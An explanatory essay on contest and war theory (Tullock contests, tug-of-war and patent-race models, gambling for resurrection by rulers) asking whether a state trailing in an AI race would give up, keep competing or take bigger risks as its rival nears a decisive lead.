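# Give up or gamble: how a trailing state behaves when its rival nears a decisive lead in AI

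## The question and the terms it needs

In economics and political science, a contest is a competition in which rivals spend resources to win a prize and the loser does not get its spending back. Patent races, election campaigns, lawsuits and wars all have this form. The economist Gordon Tullock published one of the standard models of contests in 1980. Later that decade, Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied contests that unfold in stages, where one rival can pull ahead long before anyone wins.

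Competition between states over artificial intelligence (AI) fits the same description. Two states are building increasingly capable AI systems, and one of them, the leader, is clearly ahead of the other, the laggard. The contest may also have a finish, a level of AI that would let the first state to reach it settle the balance of power for good. Writers on the subject usually have the United States and China in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which argues that racing serves no state's interest, points out that the American government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. But other states could fill either role. The question is what the laggard does as the leader gets close to the finish.

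### What a trailing state can do

The trailing state has five options. It can keep racing, slow down or stop, try a riskier path to catch up, disrupt the leader's project, or seek a deal.

To keep racing means to keep paying for chips, electricity and researchers. Some of the trailing state's progress also comes from the leader's discoveries, which spread through publications, products and people. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of two countries developing AI that separates the trailing state's own research from this diffusion. In its worked example, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the trailing state's progress at the start, but that figure follows from the model's assumptions and nobody has measured it. If the true share is close to that, a trailing state could keep progressing for some time on a modest budget, as long as there is a leader to learn from.

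A state that slows down can shift its chips from training stronger models to serving customers or to safety research. It matters a good deal whether stopping is final. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) models a contest with safe and risky moves in which a player who stops cannot return. A state that halts its most ambitious training runs can restart them later, and in Gan's model its stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime.

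A riskier path can mean betting on an untried design that could produce a leap or nothing at all, or it can mean skipping safety work to go faster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the second kind. Each of two states either pauses or races toward superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all economically relevant work. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A failed design mostly hurts the state that tried it, whereas a loss of control over a superintelligent system would hurt both states.

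Disrupting the leader includes sabotage, in which a state uses its own resources to set a rival back without advancing its own project, for example by damaging a data centre or corrupting a training run. The most extreme form of disruption is preventive war, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count among the catastrophic risks of an AI race. Stealing the leader's model is not disruption, because it moves the thief forward without setting the leader back.

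Finally, a deal binds both sides, so the laggard cannot choose it unless the leader wants it too. Gan discusses "Plan A", a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause AI development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its chips, and inspectors would count them and audit the data centres.

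### Two predictions about two choices

Contest theory predicts that a competitor far enough behind gives up, or at least spends less, because extra spending would do little to improve its poor chance of winning. The leader, facing less competition, can then ease off too. Konrad (2010) calls this the discouragement effect in *Dynamic Contests*, a survey of the field. Applied to AI, it suggests that a trailing state would gradually stop competing at the frontier and spend its money elsewhere.

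Theories of war and of agency (the study of people who decide on behalf of others) make a more alarming prediction, that a side about to lose will gamble because it has little left to protect. A failed gamble leaves it scarcely worse off than the defeat it already faces, and a successful one saves it. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) gave this idea its usual name in the study of war, "gambling for resurrection". *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) describes a milder version as the "common wisdom" about tournaments, that those in front play safe and those behind take chances. A trailing state that gambled in this way would try for a drastic leap in AI or strike at its rival.

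The two predictions concern different choices, although they sound like opposites. Contest theory is mostly about how much effort the laggard puts in, and the gambling argument is about how much risk it accepts.

Effort means the resources that a player spends to advance in a contest and loses whether or not it wins. A candidate who spends 40 million dollars on a losing campaign does not get the money back. Risk is how widely the possible results of that effort vary. Suppose a state has 10 billion dollars for AI. It can scale up a training method that it knows works, or put the money into an untried one. Both options take the same effort, but the second is riskier. The state might also cut its budget to 2 billion and stake all of it on the untried method, which would fit both the prediction that it gives up and the prediction that it gambles. Testing these predictions therefore requires looking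 at both effort and risk, since a fall in a trailing state's spending is not evidence that it has become cautious.

Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, express the distinction between effort and noise as Y = X + ε, where Y is a player's output, X is its effort and ε is random noise with an average of zero. The player chooses both its effort and the shape of the noise, as long as output never falls below zero. Liu describes the same two choices as "whether" and "how" to exert effort.

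The predictions conflict in one case, because a state that has stopped AI research altogether cannot also gamble on it. It could still attack the leader's project or negotiate. Effort and risk don't describe those two options very well, because sabotage changes the leader's position and a deal changes the contest itself.

### Moves, battles and values

A high-variance move is an action whose results are widely spread, and its average result may be worse than the safe action's. Suppose the laggard is 4 points behind with one turn left, and the leader will not score again. The safe move gains 2 points for certain. The risky move gains 6 points one time in four and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.5. The safe move has the higher average but always loses, while the risky move wins a quarter of the time. This is why *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (2011), an analysis of tactics in sport,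 equates risk with the variance of a team's final score and treats it separately from the mean.

Kim and colleagues take an engineering example from the Rainhill Trials of 1829, which the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held to find the best locomotive. One entry, the *Cycloped*, ran on horse power and was fairly predictable. The *Novelty*, a new type of steam engine, might have outclassed everything or failed spectacularly. The classic military example is a general who strips soldiers from one stretch of the front to break through on another. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2008), which studies rulers who fight to stay in office, uses that example but formally defines a gamble more narrowly, as a move that spreads the outcomes without changing their average. The usual sense of "gambling for resurrection" also includes moves with a poor average outcome.

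Many models divide a contest into a series of battles and add a rule for how battle wins decide the contest. In a race, the first player to reach a fixed number of wins (or a fixed amount of progress) takes the prize. The men's final at Wimbledon is a race to three sets. Konrad describes the state of such a race by the number of wins each side still needs, so the final starts at (3,3) and moves to (2,3) when player A wins the first set, which A keeps even after losing later sets.

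In a tug-of-war the winner is the first player to get a fixed number of wins ahead, so a win by one side cancels a win by the other. In tennis, for example, a player at deuce must get two points ahead to win the game, so if A wins a point and B wins the next, the score returns to deuce. A tug-of-war has no maximum length. An AI contest with a fixed target capability looks more like a race, while a struggle for military predominance, where each side's gain undoes some of the other's, is closer to a tug-of-war.

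The models also need a rule for who wins a single battle. A player's expected payoff from one battle is *p* × *v* − *e*, where *p* is its chance of winning, *v* is what winning is worth to it and *e* is its effort. In an all-pay auction, the side with the higher effort always wins, and neither side recovers its effort. If the prize is worth 10, A's effort is 3 and B's is 2, then A's payoff is 7 and B's is −2.

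In a Tullock contest, higher effort raises the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. In the simplest version, Tullock's lottery, A's chance is its share of total effort, 3/(3 + 2), or 60 percent. The expected payoffs are 3 for A and 2 for B. The general formula for A's chance is *x*^r/(*x*^r + *y*^r), where *x* is A's effort, *y* is B's, and *r* controls how strongly effort affects the chance of winning. With *r* at one half, A's chance in the same example falls to about 55 percent. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, allow values of *r* up to 1.

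This choice matters for a trailing player, because in an all-pay auction it cannot get lucky against a rival who outspends it. Konrad and Kovenock (2005), in *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War*, build their tug-of-war from all-pay auctions. *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War* uses Tullock battles for the same game, and the outcome for the trailing player is very different.

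Long contests delay payoffs, and a delayed payoff is worth less today. The discount factor is the number below 1 that multiplies a payoff for each period of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a prize of 100 that arrives in two periods is worth 81 now. If winning it takes an effort of 10 today and 10 in the next period, the plan is worth 81 − 10 − 9 = 62.

A continuation value is what a player can expect to gain from the present state onward, leaving out past spending. One period into the plan above, the first 10 has been spent, the second is due and the prize is one period away, so the continuation value is 90 − 10 = 80. The same definition applies when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose two evenly matched players have both reached the last battle of a race and are competing for a prize of 1 under the rules of Tullock's lottery. In equilibrium each spends a quarter of the prize and wins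 half the time, so each has a continuation value of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. A player's incentive to make an effort in any battle is its continuation value after a win minus its continuation value after a loss. Most of the arguments about laggards depend on the size of that difference.

Calculating these values requires an assumption about how both sides will play later. The usual choice is a Markov perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that depend only on the current state of the contest and are best replies to each other from every such state. Suppose A leads a tug-of-war by one. B makes the same effort whether A won one battle or won three and lost two, and neither player could do better by changing its own plan while the other's stays the same. Because the strategies must be best replies from every state of the contest, bluffs are ruled out. B cannot deter A by threatening to spend ruinously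 if A takes one more step, unless B would want to spend that much once A had taken it. The assumption also leaves out grudges and reputations, which real states have.

### What "near a decisive finish" means

In a model built from battles, the leader is near the finish when it has few steps left. In a race at (1,3), for example, the leader needs one more win and the laggard needs three. In a tug-of-war with a winning margin of five, a leader that is four ahead is one win from victory.

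In Liu's model, which has no fixed number of steps, the leader has a constant chance per unit of time of finishing, whatever the size of its lead. At a rate of 0.1 a month, the chance that it finishes within the next month is a little under 10 percent, and within a year about 70 percent. The leader is near the finish when this rate is high. The size of the gap is separate, so a player can be slightly behind a rival that may finish next month, or far behind one that is years from finishing.

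Measuring the distance left in steps and in months can also give different answers. Gan measures capability on an index from 0, AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his scenario, going from 0 to 1 at full speed takes 18 months, but progress accelerates, so the leader reaches the halfway mark only after about 15. A leader halfway along the index would then have about three months left. The gap between leader and follower can also be measured in more than one way. Gan's follower is six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch up even if the leader stopped, because there is less to copy as the gap narrows. Both figures come from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, and neither is an estimate of any real country's position.

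Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change the balance of power between states. It need not match humans at everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that the goal of an AI race could be any system strong enough to give its owner a decisive advantage.

A decisive advantage is a lead so large that the rival can no longer resist or recover. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage more strictly, as one sufficient for complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) instead stresses duration, describing a point beyond which the leader could keep its lead indefinitely or even widen it. The loss of any chance to recover is what matters to a trailing state deciding what to do now, whether or not the leader would dominate the whole world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race needs an end state of this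 kind. Countries compete over economic output, they note, but that competition has no finish, and a state that fell behind in AI might catch up in time if its rival had no decisive advantage.

Roussel and colleagues represent the winner's advantage on a scale from 0, where coming first brings no special benefit, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Whether a lead in AI would be decisive is disputed, and the trailing state has to choose before anyone knows. Its choice depends on how close it thinks the finish is and how much it thinks it would lose if its rival finished first, and it may be wrong about both.

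## Why a player far behind stops competing

A laggard may stop competing because it has a poor chance of winning and, according to the discouragement argument, because catching up may be worth very little. Poor odds alone are not enough to explain quitting, since a long shot can be worth taking if it is cheap. But a laggard that draws level then faces an expensive contest against a rival that wants the prize as much as it does. If the two sides will spend about as much on that contest as winning it is worth, the laggard gains nothing by catching up and does better to save its money.

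### A tug-of-war without luck

Konrad and Kovenock give the sharpest version of the argument. In their tug-of-war, players A and B move along a line of states numbered from 0 to *m*. A wins the contest if the state reaches 0, and B wins if it reaches *m*. In each period the players compete in an all-pay auction, and the state falls by one if A wins the auction or rises by one if B does. The prize is worth *Z*<sub>A</sub> to A and *Z*<sub>B</sub> to B, the loser gets nothing, and both players have the same discount factor δ. A player that spends half as much on each unit of effort behaves exactly like one whose prize is twice as large, so *Z* reflects both how much a player wants to win and how good it is at competing.

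The solution depends on a known result about single all-pay auctions. Suppose winning is worth 80 to one player and 50 to the other. Neither can settle on a predictable effort, because a rival that expected 30 would spend 31. So both choose at random between 0 and 50, the most the second player would spend. On average, the first player gains 30, the difference between the two values, and the second gains nothing. When winning is worth the same to both, neither expects to gain anything, and their combined spending equals the value of the prize on average.

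Suppose a tug-of-war has *m* = 6, δ = 0.9 and a prize of 100 for each player. It starts in state 3, where each side needs three wins in a row to finish. Assume for the moment that whoever loses the first battle gives up. If A wins it, the state moves to 2, and A then wins two more battles unopposed. In state 2 the prize is two periods away, so it is worth 100 × 0.9² = 81 to A, which is worth 72.9 one period earlier in state 3. The same is true for B, so the players fight an all-pay auction in which winning is worth 72.9 to each. Each draws its effort at random from between 0 and 72.9, exerts 36.45 on average and wins half the time. Each player's expected winnings are also 36.45, so its expected payoff in state 3 is zero.

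The loser would give up. In state 2, B is one win behind. If B loses again, the state moves to 1, where B is further behind and its expected payoff is zero. If B wins, the state returns to 3, where its expected payoff is also zero. B therefore gains nothing by winning this battle and makes no effort. A meets no resistance, so it makes no effort either.

Proposition 3 of the paper gives the general result. When δ<sup>*j*</sup>*Z*<sub>A</sub> equals δ<sup>*m*−*j*</sup>*Z*<sub>B</sub> at some state *j*, the players fight only at that state, and each player's effort is uniformly distributed between 0 and that common value, which is 0.9³ × 100 = 72.9 in the example. A player can therefore be "far behind" after losing a single battle. B has the same abilities as before and would still win if it took the next four battles. It stops because winning the first of them would only return it to a fight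 from which it expects no net gain. The money it has already spent makes no difference, since B cannot recover it either way.

When the prizes are equal, the same result holds however patient the players are. It holds for every discount factor below 1, and *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War* reports a later proof by Vojnović that it also holds without discounting.

### When one side is stronger

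When the players are unequal, the fighting can spread to two neighbouring states. Suppose A's prize is 120 and B's is still 100. We can look for a fight where the advantage passes from one player to the other, and we find that point by working out what each player would get from a given state if its rival gave up there.

| State | A's prize if B gives up | B's prize if A gives up | A's continuation value | B's continuation value |
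|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108.0 | 59.0 | 108.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 97.2 | 65.6 | 97.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 72.9 | 76.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 78.7 | 81.0 | 0 | 11.9 |
| 5 | 70.9 | 90.0 | 0 | 90.0 |

A has more to gain in state 3, and B has more to gain in state 4. Konrad and Kovenock call these the tipping states, because a win there by the player with more to gain settles the contest without further effort. In every other state, one player's continuation value is zero whether it wins or loses the next battle, so it doesn't fight.

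The values in the tipping states depend on each other. If A wins in state 3, the game moves to state 2, which is worth 97.2 to A. If B wins, it moves to state 4, which is worth 11.9 to B. By the rule for all-pay auctions, A's expected value in state 3 is the difference between these values, discounted by one period: 0.9 × (97.2 − 11.9) ≈ 76.7. Likewise, B's expected value in state 4 is 0.9 × (90 − 76.7) ≈ 11.9. Proposition 1 gives the same numbers directly, with (87.48 − 72.9)/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 76.7 for A in state 3 and (81 − 78.73)/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 11.9 for B in state 4.

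In state 3, winning is worth 87.5 to A but only 10.7 to B, so B spends nothing about 88 percent of the time and wins about 6 percent of the time. In state 4, the stakes are closer, at 69.1 for A and 81 for B, and A wins about 43 percent of the time. A is well behind there, needing four wins while B needs two, but it fights hard because a win would shift the contest in its favor. Starting from the middle, A wins the whole contest about 96 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent in a single all-pay auction for the same prizes, so splitting the contest into battles makes A's modest advantage in strength much more decisive.

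Greater patience strengthens this effect. As δ rises, a distant victory loses less of its value through delay, so strength matters more relative to position. If δ in the example rises from 0.9 to 0.96, B gives up even in state 4, where it is ahead, and A wins without effort. A has to fight only in state 5, where one more loss would defeat it.

So the model predicts that the player with less to gain will stop, after accounting for distance, strength and the size of the prize, and that player is not always the one behind. Konrad and Kovenock find a parallel in research on long-tailed macaques, where being farther from the food than her rival can cancel out a dominant female's strength. A gap in AI capability is therefore not enough to predict that the trailing state will give up, because a trailing state with a larger economy, or one that cares more about the outcome, may be the stronger player.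 A cost of losing, which this model sets at zero, would also raise the stakes.

### From races to patents

The same reasoning works in a race, where wins are never cancelled. Konrad shows this by working backward from the last battle. Let the prize be 1 for both players, and let (1,2) mean that A needs one more win and B needs two. At (1,1), the players fight a level all-pay auction, so each has an expected payoff of zero. At (1,2), A gets the prize if it wins, and the race moves to (1,1) if it loses. B gains nothing either way, because even a win only takes it to (1,1). B therefore doesn't fight, and A takes the prize without effort. So at (2,2), whoever wins the next battle goes on to take the whole prize, although that battle can't end the race.

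Discouragement ends the competition once somebody is ahead, but it also makes the competition before that point fiercer, because the winner of an early battle can expect little resistance afterward. A state that believed this argument would spend heavily while the two sides were level and very little after falling behind. *Deng and colleagues* cite a well-known application to American presidential primaries, where the argument explains why candidates put so much into early states such as New Hampshire.

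The idea goes back to work on firms competing for patents. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) studied two players racing to a finishing line and found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Otherwise, competition affects the winner only in the opening stage. Who wins depends on how much each player values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future, how efficiently it makes progress and how far it has to go. Harris and Vickers concluded that a monopolist defending its position may have little to fear from a potential competitor in a patent race.

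In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found conditions under which even a tiny head start makes the rival quit at once. They called this "ε-preemption", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. In their basic model, a firm's chance of making a discovery grows with the time it has spent on research, and research costs a fixed amount per month. One firm starts slightly earlier, and the race is profitable for one firm alone but not for two if neither drops out.

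If both firms stayed in, the one that started earlier would be the first to gain enough experience to profit from continuing even against a competitor. From then on it would never quit, and the later firm, still facing a loss, would have to. Both can foresee this, so the later firm quits at the start. Discovery in this model depends partly on luck, but the later firm quits even if its chance is almost as good as the earlier firm's, because it can never become the more likely winner.

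The conclusion that a follower stops competing depends heavily on the follower having no way to jump ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues also consider two-stage research, where a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the patent. A firm with less experience may still get lucky and make the preliminary invention first.

Suppose the patent is worth 100, research costs 2 a month and firms discount the future by 1 percent a month. The monthly chance of success is 5 percent in the first stage and 10 percent in the second. A firm alone in the second stage expects to gain about 73, and two firms there expect about 38 each. Before either firm makes the preliminary invention, a month of research gives each a 5 percent chance of a position worth 73. That chance is worth about 3.6, more than the research costs, so both firms compete. Once one succeeds, the other's 5 percent chance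 leads only to a shared second stage and is worth about 1.9. That is less than the research costs, so the laggard still gives up, but only after its rival has made the preliminary invention.

Secrecy can also keep the follower in the race. If each firm sees its rival's research only after a delay, a follower can speed up and take the lead before the leader reacts. As the delay shrinks to zero, this opportunity disappears and the follower again quits immediately. States can see each other's published models but not everything in each other's laboratories, so this version seems closer to an AI contest than one in which each side sees everything the other does.

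Fudenberg and colleagues' result also depends on the assumption that the race is unprofitable if both firms stay in. If research paid for itself even with a rival present, neither firm would have a reason to leave.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) then combined luck in research with strategic behaviour throughout the race. The leader still made more effort than the follower, and efforts rose as the gap between them narrowed. This result is weaker than the claim that the follower quits, but unlike that claim, it holds under most changes to the model.

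### Prizes for winning a battle

In the models so far, a battle matters only because it brings a player closer to the final prize. In *Multi-battle contests* (2006; journal version 2009), Konrad and Kovenock studied a race in which the winner of each battle also receives an immediate prize. Their examples include the cup and sponsorship a driver gains by winning a single Formula 1 race, whatever happens in the championship. In research, the equivalent might be a discovery that cuts the cost of a firm's other products.

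If the battle prizes are zero, a player with a large enough lead wins the remaining battles without effort, as in the earlier result. If the prizes are positive, both players compete in every battle until one has won the contest, and either can come back from any deficit.

Suppose the final prize is worth 100 points to each player, each battle carries a prize of 10 points, and neither player discounts the future. When the players are level, their combined effort averages 110 points per battle. When one player is a single win behind, the trailing player's effort averages less than half a point, and it wins the next battle only 4.5 percent of the time. But when it is two or more wins behind, each player's effort averages 5 points and each wins half the time.

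The laggard competes harder when it is two wins behind than when it is one behind. If a leader that is one win ahead loses the next battle, the players are level again and it loses the whole value of its lead, so it is willing to spend far more than the laggard. When the leader is two wins ahead, one battle does little to change either player's chance of winning the final prize, and they compete on equal terms for the 10.

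The laggard's continued effort is therefore not really an attempt to win the contest. Suppose it needs three wins and the leader needs one. It must win three battles in a row, with chances of 50, 4.5 and 50 percent, so its chance of winning the contest is about 1.1 percent. Konrad and Kovenock write that such a player may take the final prize "with a considerable probability", but this is true only if the battle prizes are large. If each were worth as much as the final prize, the laggard's chance would rise to about 6 percent.

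Each generation of AI models can earn revenue, help scientists and serve the armed forces. A trailing state would therefore have a reason to keep building models even after giving up on a decisive advantage. It would budget according to what the next generation was worth to it, so its spending could fall steeply from the level of an even contest without reaching zero.

### What luck changes

The all-pay auction produces the most extreme results because it leaves no room for luck, which helps a player who is behind.

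The first is that a small effort buys a small chance, so a laggard whose rival outspends it can still win the battle.

Luck also gives the laggard a reason to catch up, because the players use up less of the prize in a level contest. In Tullock's lottery, effort raises a player's chances only gradually, so the players stop spending well before they have used up the prize. A level last battle for a prize of 1 is therefore still worth 1/4 to each of them, as in the earlier example. Konrad uses this to work out what happens at (1,2). The leader gets 1 if it wins and a position worth 1/4 if it loses, so the battle is worth 3/4 to it. The laggard gets the position worth 1/4 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so the battle is worth 1/4 to it.

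With those stakes, the leader spends about 0.14 and the laggard about 0.05, and the laggard wins the battle a quarter of the time. The laggard still competes, but it spends less than a fifth of what it would if the players were level at (1,1). Its expected gain from the whole contest is 1/64, compared with 1/4 at (1,1).

*Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War* extends this to a tug-of-war with any winning margin. Effort *e* costs *e*²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last, and the players do not discount the future. Both sides then make some effort in every battle until the contest is over. The lead can change hands, and the trailing player always has some chance of winning.

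The laggard is still discouraged, though. The leader always makes more effort than the laggard, and the ratio grows as the gap widens. By the paper's formulas, the leader makes about 1.6 times as much effort when it is one win ahead, 2.5 times as much when it is two ahead and 4 times as much when it is three ahead. The laggard's chance of winning the next battle therefore falls from 39 percent to 29 and then to 20. The effort ratios depend only on the size of the lead, so they are the same whether the winning margin is five or fifty. But a larger winning margin reduces both players' effort in every state.

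How much the laggard cuts back also depends on what effort costs. In a contest that requires a two-win margin, a laggard that loses the first battle cuts its effort by about 30 percent under this model's quadratic costs. If every unit of effort costs the same, with the rest of the model unchanged, the cut is about 84 percent, and the laggard's chance of winning the next battle falls to 19 percent. Quadratic costs help the laggard because its first few units cost almost nothing, and they also make it harder for the leader to pull away. It is not obvious which assumption suits AI. Computing power has a market price that doesn't rise much for a modest buyer, but a state that wants a large share of the world's chips or engineers would find each additional one harder to get.

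The outcome of a battle has to be quite uncertain before the laggard has a reason to keep competing. Konrad cites work by Alcalde and Dahm showing that in an all-pay contest with only a little noise, competing can still use up the prize's whole value, in which case the argument for quitting still holds. An AI contest decided by who could buy the most chips would leave little to chance, whereas one decided by new research ideas would leave much more.

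The role of luck in the battles is also fixed in these models, so players can choose how much to spend but cannot choose a riskier way to spend it.

### Whether a lead lasts

The laggard keeps trying because luck affects each battle, but a large lead still becomes safe. Deng and colleagues prove that in a tug-of-war with noisy battles, the leader's probability of winning the contest approaches 1 as its lead grows, even if the finish is still far off. Each win increases what the leader can gain from the next battle relative to what the laggard can gain, so the leader spends relatively more and is more likely to win again. Because the laggard effectively gives up, total spending stays below the value of the prize by a fixed share, however large a lead is needed to win.

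Deng and colleagues trace the effect to a property called exchangeability, meaning that only the number of wins matters, not their order. In a tug-of-war, a player that won twice and then lost is in the same position as one that lost and then won twice. A lucky win in the first battle therefore counts as much as a win in the latest one, which they call "long memory". Fudenberg and colleagues describe the opposite extreme in some early patent models, where past research has no effect on the present chance of discovery. No firm can pull ahead in these models, so all compete vigorously until one succeeds.

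To show that long memory makes the laggard give up, Deng and colleagues examine a contest that goes to the first player to win *K* battles in a row. A single loss wipes out the leader's whole advantage. If *K* is large, a player that has just won three battles in a row is barely more likely than its rival to win the contest. The laggard therefore keeps fighting, and the players' total effort comes close to the value of the prize. The same happens in a tug-of-war that has some chance of returning to its starting point after each battle, if the margin needed to win is large enough.

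Deng and colleagues then model competition between an incumbent and a challenger in a changing environment. From time to time a shock, such as a new technology, forces the two firms to compete again for the leading position. The incumbent has a big advantage in each round, and the firm that leads after the last round takes the prize. Over many rounds the incumbent will almost certainly lose its position at some point, so the challenger has a reason to keep competing. Their examples are Nokia in mobile phones and Kodak in photography, which lost their dominance after smartphones and digital cameras arrived.

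Which of these descriptions fits AI depends on what a lead consists of. If a lead consists of chips, data and AI systems that speed up the next round of research, early wins add up and keep counting against the laggard. If a new method can make much of the old investment worthless, the laggard may do better to keep a research programme going and wait for the next change.

However, a laggard can hope for a reset only if enough time remains. In the contest for consecutive wins, the leader's advantage is fragile only while it still needs many more wins, and a challenger needs many rounds to have a good chance of displacing a strong incumbent. When the rival is one or two steps from the finish, few chances remain for a new technology to change who is ahead.

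## Why a side about to lose takes bigger risks

A trailing state that can choose its risks as well as its effort may take bigger risks as defeat approaches, provided there is a limit to how much more it can lose.

Suppose a decision-maker bears the first 20 units of any loss and others bear the rest. A safe option loses 20 for certain. A risky option loses either 10 or 30 with equal chances, so it also loses 20 on average. But the decision-maker would bear only 10 or 20, an average of 15, and therefore prefers the risky option. If its bad result worsens from 30 to 40, the average total loss rises to 25, but the decision-maker still expects to bear 15 and still prefers the risky option.

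The cap on losses matters only to someone near it. A decision-maker who expects to break even gains nothing from a swing of 10 in either direction, because neither result reaches the cap. For someone who already expects to lose 20, the same swing is worth 5 on average. Risk therefore becomes more attractive as defeat gets closer, even if the decision-maker's character and the available gambles stay the same.

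Economists use this reasoning to explain why insolvent banks make reckless loans. The shareholders have already lost their stake, so they gain if a long shot pays off, while depositors or the deposit insurer bear the loss if it fails.

### Voters who judge a war by its result

In a war, the ruler (whoever heads the government, elected or not) can be in the position of the bank's shareholders, and the population in the position of its depositors. Downs and Rocke explain how this can happen even when the public behaves sensibly.

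A head of state usually knows much more than the public about a foreign conflict. The public wants to discourage rulers from starting foolish wars and from avoiding worthwhile ones, but it cannot tell whether a decision was wise when it was made, so it decides whether to keep the ruler based on how the war turned out.

A public that removes every ruler who loses a war will sometimes remove a good one. Suppose a careful ruler goes to war only with a 70 percent chance of success, while a reckless one is content with 30 percent. The careful ruler still loses three times in ten, and the public then removes somebody who made the best available choice. Downs and Rocke count this as a harm to both the ruler and the public. But if the public forgave every defeat, the reckless ruler would have no reason to hold back.

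The rule of removing rulers who lose wars does more damage once a war is going badly. A ruler who accepts losing terms will lose office, while fighting on offers at least some chance of a result the public will accept. The ruler therefore continues a war that the public would end if it knew as much as the ruler does. Downs and Rocke call this effect paradoxical, because the same threat of removal also deters rulers from starting reckless wars.

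### A settlement and a gamble

A ruler's interests can diverge far from the country's. Suppose a country is losing a war, and a settlement would mean a certain loss of 20. A last offensive would gain 10 with a probability of 0.15 and lose 60 otherwise, for an average result of 0.15 × 10 − 0.85 × 60 = −49.5. If the ruler keeps office only when the final result is not negative, the offensive gives the ruler a 0.15 chance of staying in office, and the settlement gives none.

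The country does much better with the settlement. But the ruler is certain to lose office by settling and has a 15 percent chance of keeping it by attacking, so a ruler who cares only about office attacks. The same ruler would attack even if the chance of success were 1 percent, which would lower the average result to −59.3. This ruler would also attack if the country lost 600 instead of 60 when the attack failed.

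Real rulers presumably care somewhat about their countries. On average, the country loses 29.5 more from the attack than from the settlement. A ruler who felt that whole loss as their own would attack only if staying in office were worth at least 29.5/0.15, or about 197, nearly ten times the loss from the settlement. A ruler who felt a tenth of it would attack if office were worth about 20 or more. The argument therefore still holds for rulers who have some concern for their country, provided they care much more about staying in power.

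### When a moderate defeat is as bad as a total one

The ruler in this example risks only dismissal, but some rulers also risk exile, prison or death. Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, argues that the danger depends on whether the regime is a democracy, a dictatorship or a mixed regime. Only rulers of mixed regimes are likely to lose power and suffer further punishment whether the defeat is moderate or disastrous.

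Goemans's *War and Punishment*, a book on how the First World War ended, starts by treating the state as a single rational decision-maker. Each side has minimum terms it would accept, and a war can end only when those terms are compatible. Fighting shows each side how strong the other is, so a state that learns it will probably lose should ask for less. Some regimes in that position instead refuse to lower their demands, or even raise them.

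Goemans attributes this risk-taking to regimes he calls "semirepressive" and "moderately exclusionary". They keep much of the population out of power but repress it less thoroughly than a dictatorship does, and their rulers expect severe punishment at home for even a moderate defeat. On his account, democratic rulers appease the public by withdrawing quickly from a war they are not winning. Dictators also settle, so that their internal enemies do not overthrow them.

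The earlier example shows why a harsh penalty for a moderate defeat encourages gambling. Suppose a ruler values keeping office at 100, dismissal at 0, and dismissal followed by prison or death at −100. The offensive again has a 0.15 probability of success.

A ruler who would face dismissal after a settlement and prison after a disaster will settle, because the settlement is worth 0 and the offensive is worth 0.15 × 100 − 0.85 × 100 = −70. A ruler who would go to prison in either case will attack, because the offensive is still worth −70 but the settlement is worth −100. The offensive is equally bad for both rulers, and they choose differently because they would fare differently after a moderate defeat.

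The same arithmetic makes it harder to explain why democracies would settle. A ruler who faces dismissal and nothing worse, however large the defeat, gets 0 from the settlement and 15 from the offensive, and so should gamble, as Downs and Rocke's argument suggests. Goemans's prediction therefore needs a further assumption, such as a worse fate for democratic rulers after a disaster or some concern for their country or party. A modest amount of concern might be enough, because gambling improves this ruler's expected payoff by only 15, compared with 30 for the ruler who faces prison either way.

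In Debs and Goemans's model (*Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, 2010), a ruler is more willing to make concessions when the outcome of a conflict has less effect on their hold on office and when losing office has milder consequences. This implies that an enemy who wants a settlement may get one more easily by letting the ruler retire safely than by demanding a trial.

### Gambling when everyone has the same information

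Downs and Rocke trace the problem to what the public cannot see. Goemans and Fey show that rulers may gamble even when everyone knows how the war is going and what the gamble involves. In their model, the ruler needs the support of a majority of the "selectorate", the people with a say in who governs. Each member is more likely to support the ruler the better the country does in the dispute.

If the selectorate has *n* members and each supports the ruler with probability *s*, the ruler's chance of keeping office is approximately Φ(√*n*(*s* − 1/2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the simplest case, *s* equals the country's share of whatever is in dispute. With 200 members, the ruler's chance is then 0.2 percent if the country gets a 30 percent share, 8 percent if it gets 40, 50 percent if it gets half, and 92 percent if it gets 60.

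These chances follow an S-shaped curve. Below the halfway point, each gain helps the ruler more than the last, so the ruler welcomes risk. Above it, each gain helps less, so the ruler avoids risk. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rulers who like risk are rare. Goemans and Fey reply that his claim applies to rulers who like risk whatever the outcome, whereas the rulers they describe become cautious once they are safe.

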